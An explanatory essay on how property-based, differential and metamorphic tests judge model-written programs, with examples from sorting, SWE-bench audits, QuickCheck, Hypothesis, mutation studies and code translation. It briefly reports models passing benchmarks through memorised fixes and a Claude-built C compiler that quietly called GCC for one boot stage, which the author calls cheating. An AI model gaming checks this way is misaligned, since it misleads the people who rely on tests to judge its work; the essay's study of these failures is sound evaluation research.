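# Property-based, differential and metamorphic testing as signals of intended behaviour

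## Three ways to test a program without listing its answers

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and deciding whether its behaviour is acceptable. The most common kind of test pairs an input with the answer the program should give. Language models now write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and developers use tests to choose among a model's attempts, to have the model correct its mistakes, and to train it. In each case developers use the test in place of the judgement of the person who asked for the program, so it matters how much of what that person intended is covered by the test.

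Some kinds of test need no list of expected answers. A property-based test checks that a general statement holds on many generated inputs. A differential test runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. All three cover inputs that nobody wrote by hand. But the behaviour they check for can differ from what the user wanted, as a small sorting task shows.

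### What a fixed example leaves out

Suppose a user has a list of records, each with a numeric key and a name, and wants the list sorted by key. Someone writing a fixed example test picks an input, say (2, Cy), (1, Al), and writes down the expected output, (1, Al), (2, Cy). The test runs the candidate program (the one the model wrote) and compares its output with the expected one.

A correct sort passes this test, but so does a program that drops every record whose key has already appeared, because no key repeats in this list. A program that does no sorting also passes if it recognises this one input and returns the stored answer. The test's writer can add a list with a repeated key, such as (2, Cy), (1, Bo), (1, Al). She must then specify whether Bo or Al comes first, although the user does not care, and either order will make the test reject some program that does what the user asked for.

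Professional test suites have the same problem. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024, and model developers adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests. It succeeds only if the tests that failed before the fix now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Three engineers reviewed every task before it was included.

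That review missed many flawed tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require specific implementation details. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes on import. In another 18.8%, the tests cover behaviour that the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

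The 59.4% covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which is a minimum because the audit did not examine the other 362. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

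METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by contrast, reports a smaller check in which wrong tests were rare. Maintainers of three of the projects read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With 27 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 19%. METR also asked its maintainers whether they would merge a patch, which is a harder standard than whether the patch works. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Some fixes that OpenAI's engineers would count as wrongly failed may therefore count as rightly failed in METR's figures. It seems safe to say that wrong tests are common among the tasks strong models fail, but their rate across the whole benchmark is much less certain.

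Memorisation makes wrong tests harder to notice. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the approximate Django release that introduced it. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original human fix, or details of it, for some tasks. A model that remembers the fix can raise its score by passing tests that a solution based only on the description would fail.

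### The oracle problem and three answers to it

Testers call whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on an input is acceptable the oracle. In a fixed example test, the oracle is the stored answer. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle for inputs that have no stored answer. Elaine Weyuker gave a clear example in 1982 with what she called non-testable programs, which people write to find answers they do not have. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed 694 publications on oracles and related matters and judged that researchers had made much more progress on generating test inputs than on checking the outputs. Where no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person reading the results.

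A property-based test puts a property in place of the stored answer. A property is a statement about inputs and outputs that should hold for every valid input, such as "the output is in order of key"; when it constrains a function's output, programmers also call it a postcondition. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

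∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where f is the program, X is the set of possible inputs, P is the property, and pre is the precondition, the condition an input must meet to count as valid. Nobody can try every x, so a generator (the code that produces the inputs) samples some of them. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, draws 100 by default. An input on which the property fails is a counterexample, and the library shrinks it, reducing it to a smaller input that still fails, before reporting it. The tester never needs to know what f(x) is, only how to recognise a value that it cannot be.

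In a differential test, the oracle is a second program. It is called a reference implementation if the tester treats its behaviour as correct, and it might be last year's version or a slow, simple program that does the same job. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Weyuker's "pseudo-oracle", an alternative version written by a separate team, perhaps in a different programming language. Given two independently produced programs f₁ and f₂, the test passes on an input x when f₁(x) = f₂(x). With more than two versions, a majority vote can settle disagreements. The tester need not be able to state any property of the answer, but her test will treat the reference's faults and quirks as correct, and she must decide how closely the outputs have to agree.

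A metamorphic test checks a candidate program's outputs against each other. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a rule for how outputs must relate when inputs change in a known way, and runs the program at least twice. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) credits the method to Chen, Cheung and Yiu in 1998 and gives its general form as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if Rᵢ holds between the inputs, Rₒ must hold between the outputs. For the exponential function, eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, so a tester who doesn't know the value of e⁰·³ can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the results multiply to 1. Once written, the relation can be checked on as many inputs as a generator can supply, but an incorrect program can also satisfy it, such as one that returns 1 for every input.

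These methods can be combined. Hypothesis can generate the inputs for any of them, and Naziri and colleagues treat differential and metamorphic comparisons as oracles inside a property-based test. They had a coding agent write tests for ten programs, including compilers and databases, and 41% of the oracles it wrote compared an output with that of another run or another implementation. The methods are best distinguished by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from, which is a general statement in property-based testing, a second program in differential testing, and another run of the same program in metamorphic testing.

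### Four programs and four checks

Take the sorting task again. The user wants the records in order of key and has no preference about ties. The table below has four candidate programs:

- A is a stable sort, which keeps records with equal keys in the order in which they arrived.
- B returns an empty list whatever the input.
- C keeps the first record with each key and drops the rest.
- D sorts by key and puts ties in alphabetical order of name.

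The input is (2, Cy), (1, Bo), (1, Al). The metamorphic check also uses a shuffled version, (1, Al), (2, Cy), (1, Bo). Bold marks a verdict that is wrong about what the user wants.

| Candidate program | Output | Does what the user wants? | Output is ordered | Output is a permutation of the input | Output equals a stable reference sort | Shuffling the input leaves the output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
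| A: stable sort | (1, Bo), (1, Al), (2, Cy) | yes | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| B: empty list | nothing | no | **pass** | fail | fail | **pass** |
| C: drops repeated keys | (1, Bo), (2, Cy) | no | **pass** | fail | fail | fail |
| D: ties by name | (1, Al), (1, Bo), (2, Cy) | yes | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

B is useless, but it passes the ordering check because an empty list has no two records in the wrong order, and it passes the shuffling check because its output stays empty however the input is shuffled. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a program that does not do what the user intended. C also passes the ordering check, which is another false acceptance.

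The reverse mistake is a false rejection, where a check fails a program that does what the user intended. D sorts correctly, but the comparison fails it because it puts Al before Bo and the reference puts Bo before Al, a difference that doesn't matter to the user. The shuffling relation wrongly fails A, also because of how it orders ties. A is a stable sort, so it leaves ties in arrival order, and its output changes when the shuffle reverses Bo and Al. A tester who wrote that relation was thinking of lists without ties.

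In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls these two mistakes by their older names, the miss and the false alarm, and describes an oracle as a tool that helps with the decision but is sometimes wrong. Barr and colleagues define the mistakes formally by comparing the tester's actual oracle, D, with an imaginary oracle, G, that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, D(a) ⇒ G(a), which rules out false acceptance. It is complete if it accepts everything acceptable, G(a) ⇒ D(a), which rules out false rejection. They add that no oracle can in general be both.

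Sorting is one of the few tasks that two short properties describe completely: the output is ordered, and it is a permutation of the input. Checking both gives the right verdict on every row, but neither check is enough alone. A program that returns the list unchanged passes the permutation check, and Naziri and colleagues give the example of a quicksort that loses elements but still passes the ordering check.

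Repairing a check can also replace one mistake with the other. The obvious way to stop the shuffling relation from failing A is to compare only the keys of the two outputs. A's keys are 1, 1, 2 both times, so A now passes. But C's keys are 1, 2 both times, so C now passes too, although the original check caught it.

The verdicts in the table do not hold for every input. On a list whose keys are all different, A, C and D return the same thing, and C passes all four checks. Whether a test catches C therefore depends on how often the generator produces ties. If it draws ten records with keys chosen uniformly from a million values, the chance that any of 100 lists contains a tie is about half a percent. With keys from 1 to 20, about 93% of lists contain one. A test can accept a faulty program because the property is too weak, as with B, or because the property is good but the inputs never reach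 the fault.

Large test suites make both kinds of mistake. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as its successor, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests that reject working solutions. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers marked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and an agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

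### Choosing, correcting and training

Developers can use a check on a model's programs in three ways, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use each. They can have the model write several programs and keep one that passes. Satori-SWE, for example, can run tests when it selects among candidate fixes. They can also return the failure to the model as feedback for another attempt, as in RLEF, which trains models to refine a program over several turns. Or they can turn the result into a reward, a score for each attempt that training pushes the model to increase. CodeRL, for instance, trains on test results with graded penalties for different kinds of failure.

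The same wrong verdict does more harm in some of these settings than in others. Suppose a model has written A, B, C and D, and the developer wants to keep one. The comparison with a stable reference leaves only A. It wrongly discards D, but this does no harm because the developer needs only one program. The shuffling relation leaves B and D, so a developer who picks at random has an even chance of choosing B, which returns nothing.

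False rejection matters more when the verdict goes back to the model. A model that wrote A and receives a counterexample to the shuffling relation is being told to fix a program that works. It may start ordering ties alphabetically, which turns A into D and wastes only a round, or it may break something.

In training, the verdict shapes the programs the model later writes for other users. Under the ordering check alone, A and B earn the same reward, and B is much easier to write. Masud and colleagues advise developers to base the reward on running the code whenever an oracle is available, and to use measures such as similarity to a known solution only as a supplement. This advice is sensible, but B still earns full reward if the oracle checks only order.

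## The case for general properties over fixed examples

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a small Haskell library that checks general laws about a program on random inputs. The paper's first example is a function that reverses a list. Someone testing it with fixed examples would write down a few lists and their reversals. Claessen and Hughes instead wrote laws, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original, and QuickCheck tried each law on 100 random lists. Programmers have since built similar libraries for many other languages.

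The main attraction of general properties is that the tester does not have to foresee the inputs on which a program will fail. The developers of Hypothesis describe its tests as ones "which should pass for all inputs in whatever range you describe", and note that the library's random choices include edge cases the tester might not have thought about. A fixed example covers only a case that somebody thought of. If the same person or model wrote both the program and the examples, a case the author overlooked may well be missing from both.

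Properties are also short enough to read. Claessen and Hughes kept them in the same file as the functions they describe, as documentation that a machine can check. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, make the same case for software written by AI agents, which now produce code faster than people can review it. A reviewer can compare a page of properties with what the user asked for without reading the whole program. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025) adds that properties are often simpler to define than an exhaustive set of expected answers. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* argues that writing properties also forces programmers to state the assumptions behind their software, which they often discover are wrong.

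Finally, a program cannot pass by memorising answers if the test draws new inputs from a large range each time it runs. However, it can still satisfy a weak property without doing the task, as the program that returned an empty list did in the sorting example.

### How a property-based test runs

Take a function that inserts a number x into a list xs that is already in order. Claessen and Hughes test it with this property:

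ordered(xs) ⇒ ordered(insert(x, xs))

The part before the arrow is the precondition. The function's author made no promises about unordered lists, so there is no point in testing the function on them. The part after the arrow is the predicate, which the library evaluates as true or false for each input.

The generator draws a random number and a random list. If the list is out of order, QuickCheck discards it and draws again. Otherwise it runs the function and evaluates the predicate. The search stops at the first input that makes the predicate false, or after 100 valid inputs. With a strict precondition, QuickCheck might discard inputs forever, so by default it stops after 1,000 candidates and reports how many valid ones it tested. In one of Claessen and Hughes's examples, it tested 64.

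When the search finds a counterexample, the library shrinks it. Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, show why this is necessary with a binary search tree, which stores smaller keys to the left of each key and larger ones to the right. Their random test of a faulty insertion function failed on a tree of 31 nodes with arbitrary keys, but only one node mattered. The shrunken counterexample inserts −25 into a tree whose only key is −25. A programmer can see at once that the fault concerns keys the tree already holds.

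After finding a failing input, the library shrinks it in a second loop. It lists slightly smaller versions of the input, tries them in order, and moves to the first one that still fails. It repeats this from the new input until every smaller version on the list passes. QuickCheck never backtracks, so it can stop even when a smaller counterexample exists. Hypothesis's developers describe the example it reports as "the simplest possible one", which is slightly too strong because such searches don't usually guarantee the smallest failing input.

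Shrinking is also more complicated when valid inputs have to obey rules. In QuickCheck the shrinking function is separate from the generator, so it can turn a valid failing input into an invalid one, on which the property may fail for the wrong reason. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of testing compilers with random C programs. The generator avoids code whose behaviour C leaves undefined, but a shrinker that follows only the grammar is likely to put such code back. Hypothesis avoids this by shrinking the random choices that went into the generator and rerunning the generator, so any rule built into the generator still holds. However, QuickCheck's method can often produce substantially smaller counterexamples.

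### Four families of property

The simplest kind of property is a contract, which pairs a precondition with a postcondition on a single call. For example, suppose a function takes an integer n and returns r, its square root rounded down. The precondition is n ≥ 0, and the postcondition is that r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². For n = 10, only r = 3 satisfies the postcondition, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

A round-trip test applies an operation and then undoes or verifies it. Hypothesis's developers used one to find a real bug in a Python interface to Argon2, a library that scrambles passwords so that websites can store them safely. Their test scrambles a password and then checks that the original verifies against the result. Argon2's configuration options have too many combinations to list by hand.

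A tester can also check an invariant, a condition that a data structure should keep through every change. For example, if the keys in the search tree above are correctly ordered before an insertion, they should still be correctly ordered afterwards.

Stateful tests apply the same idea to a sequence of operations, because some faults appear only after several steps. Shukla and colleagues give the rule that no user can read a record without having been granted access to it. A generator could produce sequences in which users create records, share them, withdraw access and try to read them, and the test would check the rule at every read. Suppose the program caches a user's permission after the first read and doesn't clear it when the owner withdraws access. Sharing, reading and withdrawing may each look correct when tested alone. The fault appears only if the same user reads the same record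 before and after the withdrawal, and a tester writing examples by hand may never try that order.

### How often random inputs find a fault

Suppose that a share q of the inputs from a generator would expose a particular fault. A single input misses the fault with probability 1 − q, and N independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that the test finds the fault is therefore

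1 − (1 − q)^N

If each random input has a 1% chance of exposing a fault, 100 inputs will expose it 63% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, even 1,000 inputs will expose it less than 10% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 to reach 95%. These figures are approximate for real libraries. QuickCheck, for example, starts with small inputs and makes them larger as it goes, so the chance changes during a run.

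The value of q depends on the fault, the property and the generator. If the property is too weak to detect the fault, q is zero and extra inputs do not help. Otherwise, changing the generator can raise q much more than testers could practically raise N. In the sorting example, drawing the keys from a smaller range had this effect.

Claessen and Hughes tested an insertion function on random lists, with the precondition that each list was already in order. In one run of 100 tests, 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had one element, so only 19 tests inserted a number into a list of two or more. The precondition caused this imbalance because every list of length zero or one is in order, but only half of all two-element lists are, and five different numbers, randomly arranged, have only a 1 in 120 chance. An insertion function that works only on very short lists could easily pass. Claessen and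 Hughes fixed the problem by writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly.

A more serious case was their test of a unification algorithm, which looks for substitutions for variables that make two expressions identical. The program passed every test, but in over 95% of the valid cases one expression was just a variable, which makes the problem trivial. They warned that a long run of such passes can give "a false sense of security". A better generator cut the share of trivial cases to 20–25%.

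In their study of shrinking, Keles and colleagues also compared generators on red-black trees, which are search trees with extra rules that keep them balanced. Each of the 58 tasks paired a planted fault with a property that the fault breaks. When the generator drew random trees and threw away the invalid ones, QuickCheck missed about half the faults in the six minutes allowed for each. When the generator built trees by inserting random keys, QuickCheck found all 58, each within a second. The properties were the same both times, so a tester with good properties could still have missed about half the faults by using the first generator.

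### How many faults properties catch in practice

Researchers usually measure tests by making mutants, copies of a program that each contain one small deliberate fault, and counting how many the tests catch, or "kill". *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing generators, prefers this method to measuring code coverage (the share of a program that the tests execute) because higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs. *Teralizer* (2025) uses the absolute-value function as an example. If a mutant changes the condition x ≥ 0 to x = 0, the function makes positive numbers negative. A fixed test that abs(0) = 0 cannot catch this, but a test that tries many inputs will catch it as soon as one is positive.

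The best-known measurement of this kind comes from Ravi and Coblenz's *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (2025). They collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis, sorted the tests into 12 categories, and ran mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects. The average property-based test killed about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test (a small test of one piece of a program, usually a fixed example). Shukla and colleagues note that the ratio holds after controlling for coverage.

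The fifty-fold advantage is per test, and unit tests caught more mutants in total. Canedo's *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) gives more of Ravi and Coblenz's figures. Of the 1,610 mutants that the tests detected, unit tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests caught 467. Unit tests caught more in 32 of the 40 projects, property-based tests caught more in six, and two were ties. Both results are possible because the projects had far more unit tests. If the fifty-fold advantage held for the pooled totals, there would have been nearly 150 unit tests for every property-based one. The totals also imply that property-based tests caught about 245 mutants that no unit test did, so the two kinds of test seem to work best together.

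It is less clear how much the fifty-fold figure has to do with what users want. Ravi and Coblenz found that three kinds of property-based tests were over 19 times as effective as other kinds: those that look for exceptions (the errors a program raises when something goes wrong), those that check that an item is in a collection, and those that check the type of a result. Small random faults often make a program crash or return the wrong type of value, so it makes sense that these tests kill many mutants. But a program based on a misunderstanding of the user's request can run without crashing and return a value of the right type. The figure is therefore good evidence that property-based tests catch small mistakes in a finished program, but weaker evidence that they catch a program written for the wrong task.

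Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs and found 76% of the detected mutants within the first 20. Canedo reports that 350 inputs were enough for 96%. By the formula above, q must be about 3.4% for 20 inputs to have an even chance of finding a fault, so most of the mutants they caught could probably be exposed by many different inputs. Canedo takes the result as evidence against running the same tests for longer, which seems right. Catching the mutants that survive 350 inputs will probably require a different generator or a stronger property.

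Canedo's own results are much less favourable to properties. He wrote 12 sets of property-based tests for an air traffic control simulator and measured them on 366 mutants in four modules. The property-based tests killed only three mutants that his hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests killed 64 that the property-based tests missed. Per test, the property-based tests were still 6 to 33 times as efficient as the hand-written ones.

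Canedo traces part of the weakness to properties that took their expected values from the code under test. One of them checked the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path an aircraft flies while it waits to land. A mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% narrower. The test allowed a difference of only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same function and the same wrong speed. When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedures instead, the test caught eight more of the 46 mutants in that module. These results come from one author and one system, so the totals may not apply to other projects, but the same problem can probably occur wherever a property gets its expected values from the program it tests.

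Unlike these studies, *From Prompts to Properties* (Bose, 2025) tested programs that a language model had written from a description. It used StarCoder and CodeLlama, which are now of historical interest only, and 100 problems each from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python exercises. For each problem, the model listed properties that a correct solution should have and then wrote ten programs to satisfy them. Bose sorted the properties by hand and turned them into Hypothesis tests. On MBPP, 52% of StarCoder's programs passed all of their property tests, 30% passed some, and 18% failed outright. CodeLlama's figures were 48%, 32% and 20%.

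Bose concludes that unit tests may overestimate correctness, because the models scored higher on them, at 58.8% for StarCoder and 61% for CodeLlama. The comparison is unfair because these unit-test scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is normally higher than the success rate of a single program. With one attempt, StarCoder scores 49.1% on unit tests, which is below its property score, and CodeLlama scores 53.5%, which is 5.5 points above its property score. The HumanEval results are also mixed, with StarCoder at 46% on unit tests and 49% on properties, and CodeLlama at 50% and 43%. The study shows that many of these programs were wrong, but not that properties caught errors the unit tests missed.

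Holloway, Wang and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, tested this more directly, with later models. They ran model-written property tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had already passed the unit tests, and between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed. On MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, between 3.6% and 7.4% failed even among programs that had passed a held-out set of tests. A failure can mean that the property is wrong rather than the program, so these rates are upper limits on the share of programs in which the properties exposed a fault. But when the researchers checked failures by hand, 26% of them exposed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions.

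### When several properties fix the behaviour

The main objection is that most properties describe only part of what a program should do, so a wrong program can satisfy them. Such programs are easy to find for three of the four families above. A password checker that accepts every password passes the round trip. An insertion function that returns the tree unchanged preserves the invariant, and a record system that refuses every request never lets anyone read a record without permission.

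Canedo describes an aircraft in his simulator that flew a correctly shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. All the property tests for holding patterns kept passing because they checked only the order of the legs, not the aircraft's position.

The usual reply is to add more properties, and *QuCheck* (2025), a study of property-based testing for quantum programs, offers some support for this. Adding properties significantly improved fault detection, while the number of inputs per property correlated only weakly with it (r = 0.173). Quantum programs are an unusual case, but the result fits the formula, since a new property can raise q from zero and more inputs cannot.

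A set of properties fully specifies the intended behaviour if, for every valid input, the user would accept any output that satisfies all of them. The square-root contract does this by itself, because exactly one r satisfies it for each n. In the sorting task, the order and permutation properties do it together.

The reversal function shows that it matters which properties the tester picks, as well as how many. Claessen and Hughes give three laws, where ++ joins two lists:

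1. reverse([x]) = [x]
2. reverse(xs ++ ys) = reverse(ys) ++ reverse(xs)
3. reverse(reverse(xs)) = xs

A program that returns every list unchanged satisfies laws 1 and 3 but fails law 2, which requires the two parts of the list to change places. Laws 1 and 2 determine the function completely. For example, law 2 turns reverse([a, b, c]) into reverse([b, c]) ++ reverse([a]), and law 1 reduces reverse([a]) to [a]. The same steps turn reverse([b, c]) into [c, b], so the result must be [c, b, a]. This works for a list of any finite length. Law 3 follows from the other two.

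The generator matters even with a complete set of laws. A program that reverses short lists correctly but cuts off everything after the thousandth element breaks law 2, yet it will pass if the generator never produces a list longer than that.

Short, complete sets of properties are most likely to exist where an answer is easier to check than to find, which Claessen and Hughes note is often the case. For example, a tester can check a program's prime factorization by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime, which is much easier than finding them. This is not true of many everyday requests, such as a program that calculates a shop's prices with discounts. A tester can require that no price is negative and that no discount exceeds the full price, but countless discount schemes satisfy both. To specify the exact price, she would have to write down the shop's discount rules, which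 is more or less the same as writing the program.

More complete properties also give the tester more chances to make a mistake. Claessen and Hughes found errors in the properties they wrote for their unification program, but none in the program itself. One property was that applying a substitution twice has the same effect as applying it once, which is false when the substitution refers back to itself. Until they added a precondition, the test would have rejected correct programs. They judged that getting the specification right was perhaps more work than writing the program.

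So the reply succeeds for tasks like sorting, reversing a list or finding a square root, but it is much weaker for tasks whose rules the user chooses. There, a tester may find it easier to compare the program with another that already follows the rules. Testers do this even when good properties are available. The example on Hypothesis's home page checks a sorting function by comparing its output with that of Python's built-in `sorted`, and the sorting test that Bose uses to illustrate a property does the same.

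## The case for agreement with a reference implementation

When a trusted program already does the job, a tester can run it to find the right answer. This works for any input the program can handle, including cases that nobody thought of when writing the specification. For example, if the shop with its own discount rules has an old program that charges the right prices, a tester can run the old and new programs on a million random baskets and look at the ones where the totals differ. This comparison checks most of what the shop asked for, which is more or less a new program that does what the old one does.

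McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, made the classic argument for this method from his work on C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. Usually the only way to predict a random program's output is to work through the same steps as the machine. But several companies made C compilers, so McKeeman could give the same program to all of them. If one result differed, he had probably found a bug. Very few tests produced a difference, but a computer could run millions of them, and people had to look only at the differences. One compiler rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`. Several crashed on `1 ? 1 : 1/0`, which contains a division by zero that the program never carries out.

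Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) extended the method in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs that years of ordinary testing and use had missed. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes how engineers at Google compare two versions of the same program because hand-written test cases no longer scale to complex systems.

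### Choosing the inputs and the comparison rule

As in property-based testing, much depends on the inputs. McKeeman found that random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, which splits the text into words and symbols. He built generators at seven levels of quality, and some programs first compiled and ran at the fourth level, where they were grammatical and used types correctly.

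The comparison rule determines which differences count. McKeeman did not care about rounding errors, so his test programs printed only a few significant digits of each decimal number. Testers often use a tolerance instead and treat two numbers a and b as equal if |a − b| ≤ ε. Setting ε = 0.000001 works well for prices, but if the right answer is a probability of 0.0000003, a program that always returns zero will pass. With a loose tolerance, an agent speeding up code for a graphics processor could also leave out part of the calculation and still pass.

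The comparison has to treat order with similar care. In the sorting example, the comparison with a stable sort wrongly rejected program D because it put tied records in a different order. A rule that ignored the order of ties would have accepted D, but one that ignored order altogether would also have accepted a program that did no sorting.

Some inputs have no correct output to compare. The C standard leaves certain operations undefined, such as shifting a number's bits by more than its width, and a compiler may then do anything, so two correct compilers can disagree. McKeeman's system and Csmith both enforce the precondition that a test program has no undefined behaviour. Whenever McKeeman's system found a difference, it rebuilt the test program with a check around each arithmetic operation and discarded the test if a check failed. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour when it generates the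 program because, as Yang and colleagues explain, such behaviour would destroy its ability to find wrong code automatically.

The tester must also decide what to do about crashes. McKeeman treated a crash or an endless loop in his own company's compiler as a bug. If a comparison compiler crashed or looped endlessly, he discarded the test, because finding other companies' bugs was not his job. A shop replacing its pricing program might make a different choice. If the old program crashes on an empty basket, the shop presumably does not want the new one to crash too, so someone has to decide what it should do instead.

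### Translating C into Rust

Translation is a natural use for differential testing because the original program can serve as the reference. Many developers want to move code from C to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, had gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, translate C solutions to 104 programming-contest problems. They count a Rust program R as equivalent to a C program C if

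Norm(Out(R, i)) = Norm(Out(C, i)) for every i ∈ I

where I is the set of test inputs, Out is what a program prints, and Norm removes differences that don't matter.

For each problem, they hand-wrote a generator that respected the problem's limits, such as the maximum length of a list. Each generator produced 10 to 200 inputs, usually 100, including extreme values. They ran the C program on these inputs and stored its outputs as the expected answers. For about 30% of the problems, they had to write the C program themselves, and they checked it by submitting it to the contest website's judge.

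Norm collapses runs of spaces and removes blank lines at the end. This suits contest problems but not a program that prints a table, because a translation that lost the column alignment would pass. The definition also allows a tolerance of 0.000001 for decimal numbers. Liu and colleagues didn't need to use this tolerance or ignore ordering, because every output was a whole number or text.

A translation also fails if it stops with a runtime error, called a panic in Rust. A Rust program panics if it reads past the end of a list, while a C program may continue with whatever value is in memory. If the C reference did this on a test input, the rule would require the Rust program to reproduce a value that the C standard does not define. Generators that stay within a problem's limits reduce this risk, but they can't remove it if the C program has a memory fault.

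The model was given results from only two or three example cases while repairing a translation. In one full run, 97 of the 104 programs passed these examples, but nine of the 97 disagreed with the C program on the larger set of inputs. Over three runs, an average of 81% of the translations agreed with the C program on every input.

An older tool, c2rust, did better on this measure. It translates by fixed rules rather than with a language model, and 96% of its programs agreed with the originals. However, about 98% of the lines it produced were inside `unsafe` blocks, where Rust allows operations that its compiler cannot check for memory safety, so someone who wanted the translation for memory safety would gain very little. Comparison with the C program can check what the Rust program prints, but not whether it meets the user's purpose in moving to Rust, so Liu and colleagues had to count `unsafe`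 blocks separately. These appeared in only 1.2% of AdaTrans's successful translations.

Contest programs read and print plain text, so their outputs are easy to compare. Functions inside larger projects often exchange objects, such as encryption keys, that Go and Rust store in different ways. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, have a model write adapters that convert these objects to and from a shared format. Before they trust an adapter, they check that a value v survives the round trip:

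from_Rust(to_Rust(v)) = v

This check catches adapters that lose information. But if one adapter swaps two fields and the other swaps them back, the check passes and the Rust function still receives the wrong input. The later comparison may then reject a correct translation. With this method, an average of about 96% of the translated code in six Go projects compiled and matched the original on the projects' unit-test inputs.

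### A C compiler built with GCC as the reference

In February 2026, Anthropic published a much larger example. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust, with the goal of compiling Linux. He spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, because he found that Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the check on its work was nearly perfect.

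At first the agents worked from ordinary compiler test suites, and each could take a different failing test. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel. The kernel was a single pass-or-fail test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as the reference. His test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If one of 1,000 files is causing the failure and each build halves the number of suspects, ten builds are enough to find it. Each agent had a different random selection, so the agents could now work on different bugs.

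This search can fail when two files work separately but break together, because splitting the suspect files may put the two in different halves. Carlini therefore had to add delta debugging, which systematically removes parts of a failing case, to find such pairs.

After two weeks and just under $20,000 in model costs, the agents had produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But even with all its optimisations on, the code it generated ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations off. The mixed builds could not have revealed this, because a kernel can work without being efficient. For one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the compiler also called GCC, which Carlini describes as cheating. Comparing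 its output with GCC's would not detect this, because both outputs would come from GCC.

Building a working kernel was also a fairly weak test of correctness. Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith and a similar tool called YARPGen, cites results from a GitHub discussion showing that Claude's compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Csmith cannot predict what its programs should print, so the tester compares two compilers, or two settings of the same one, whereas YARPGen works out the right output as it generates the program.

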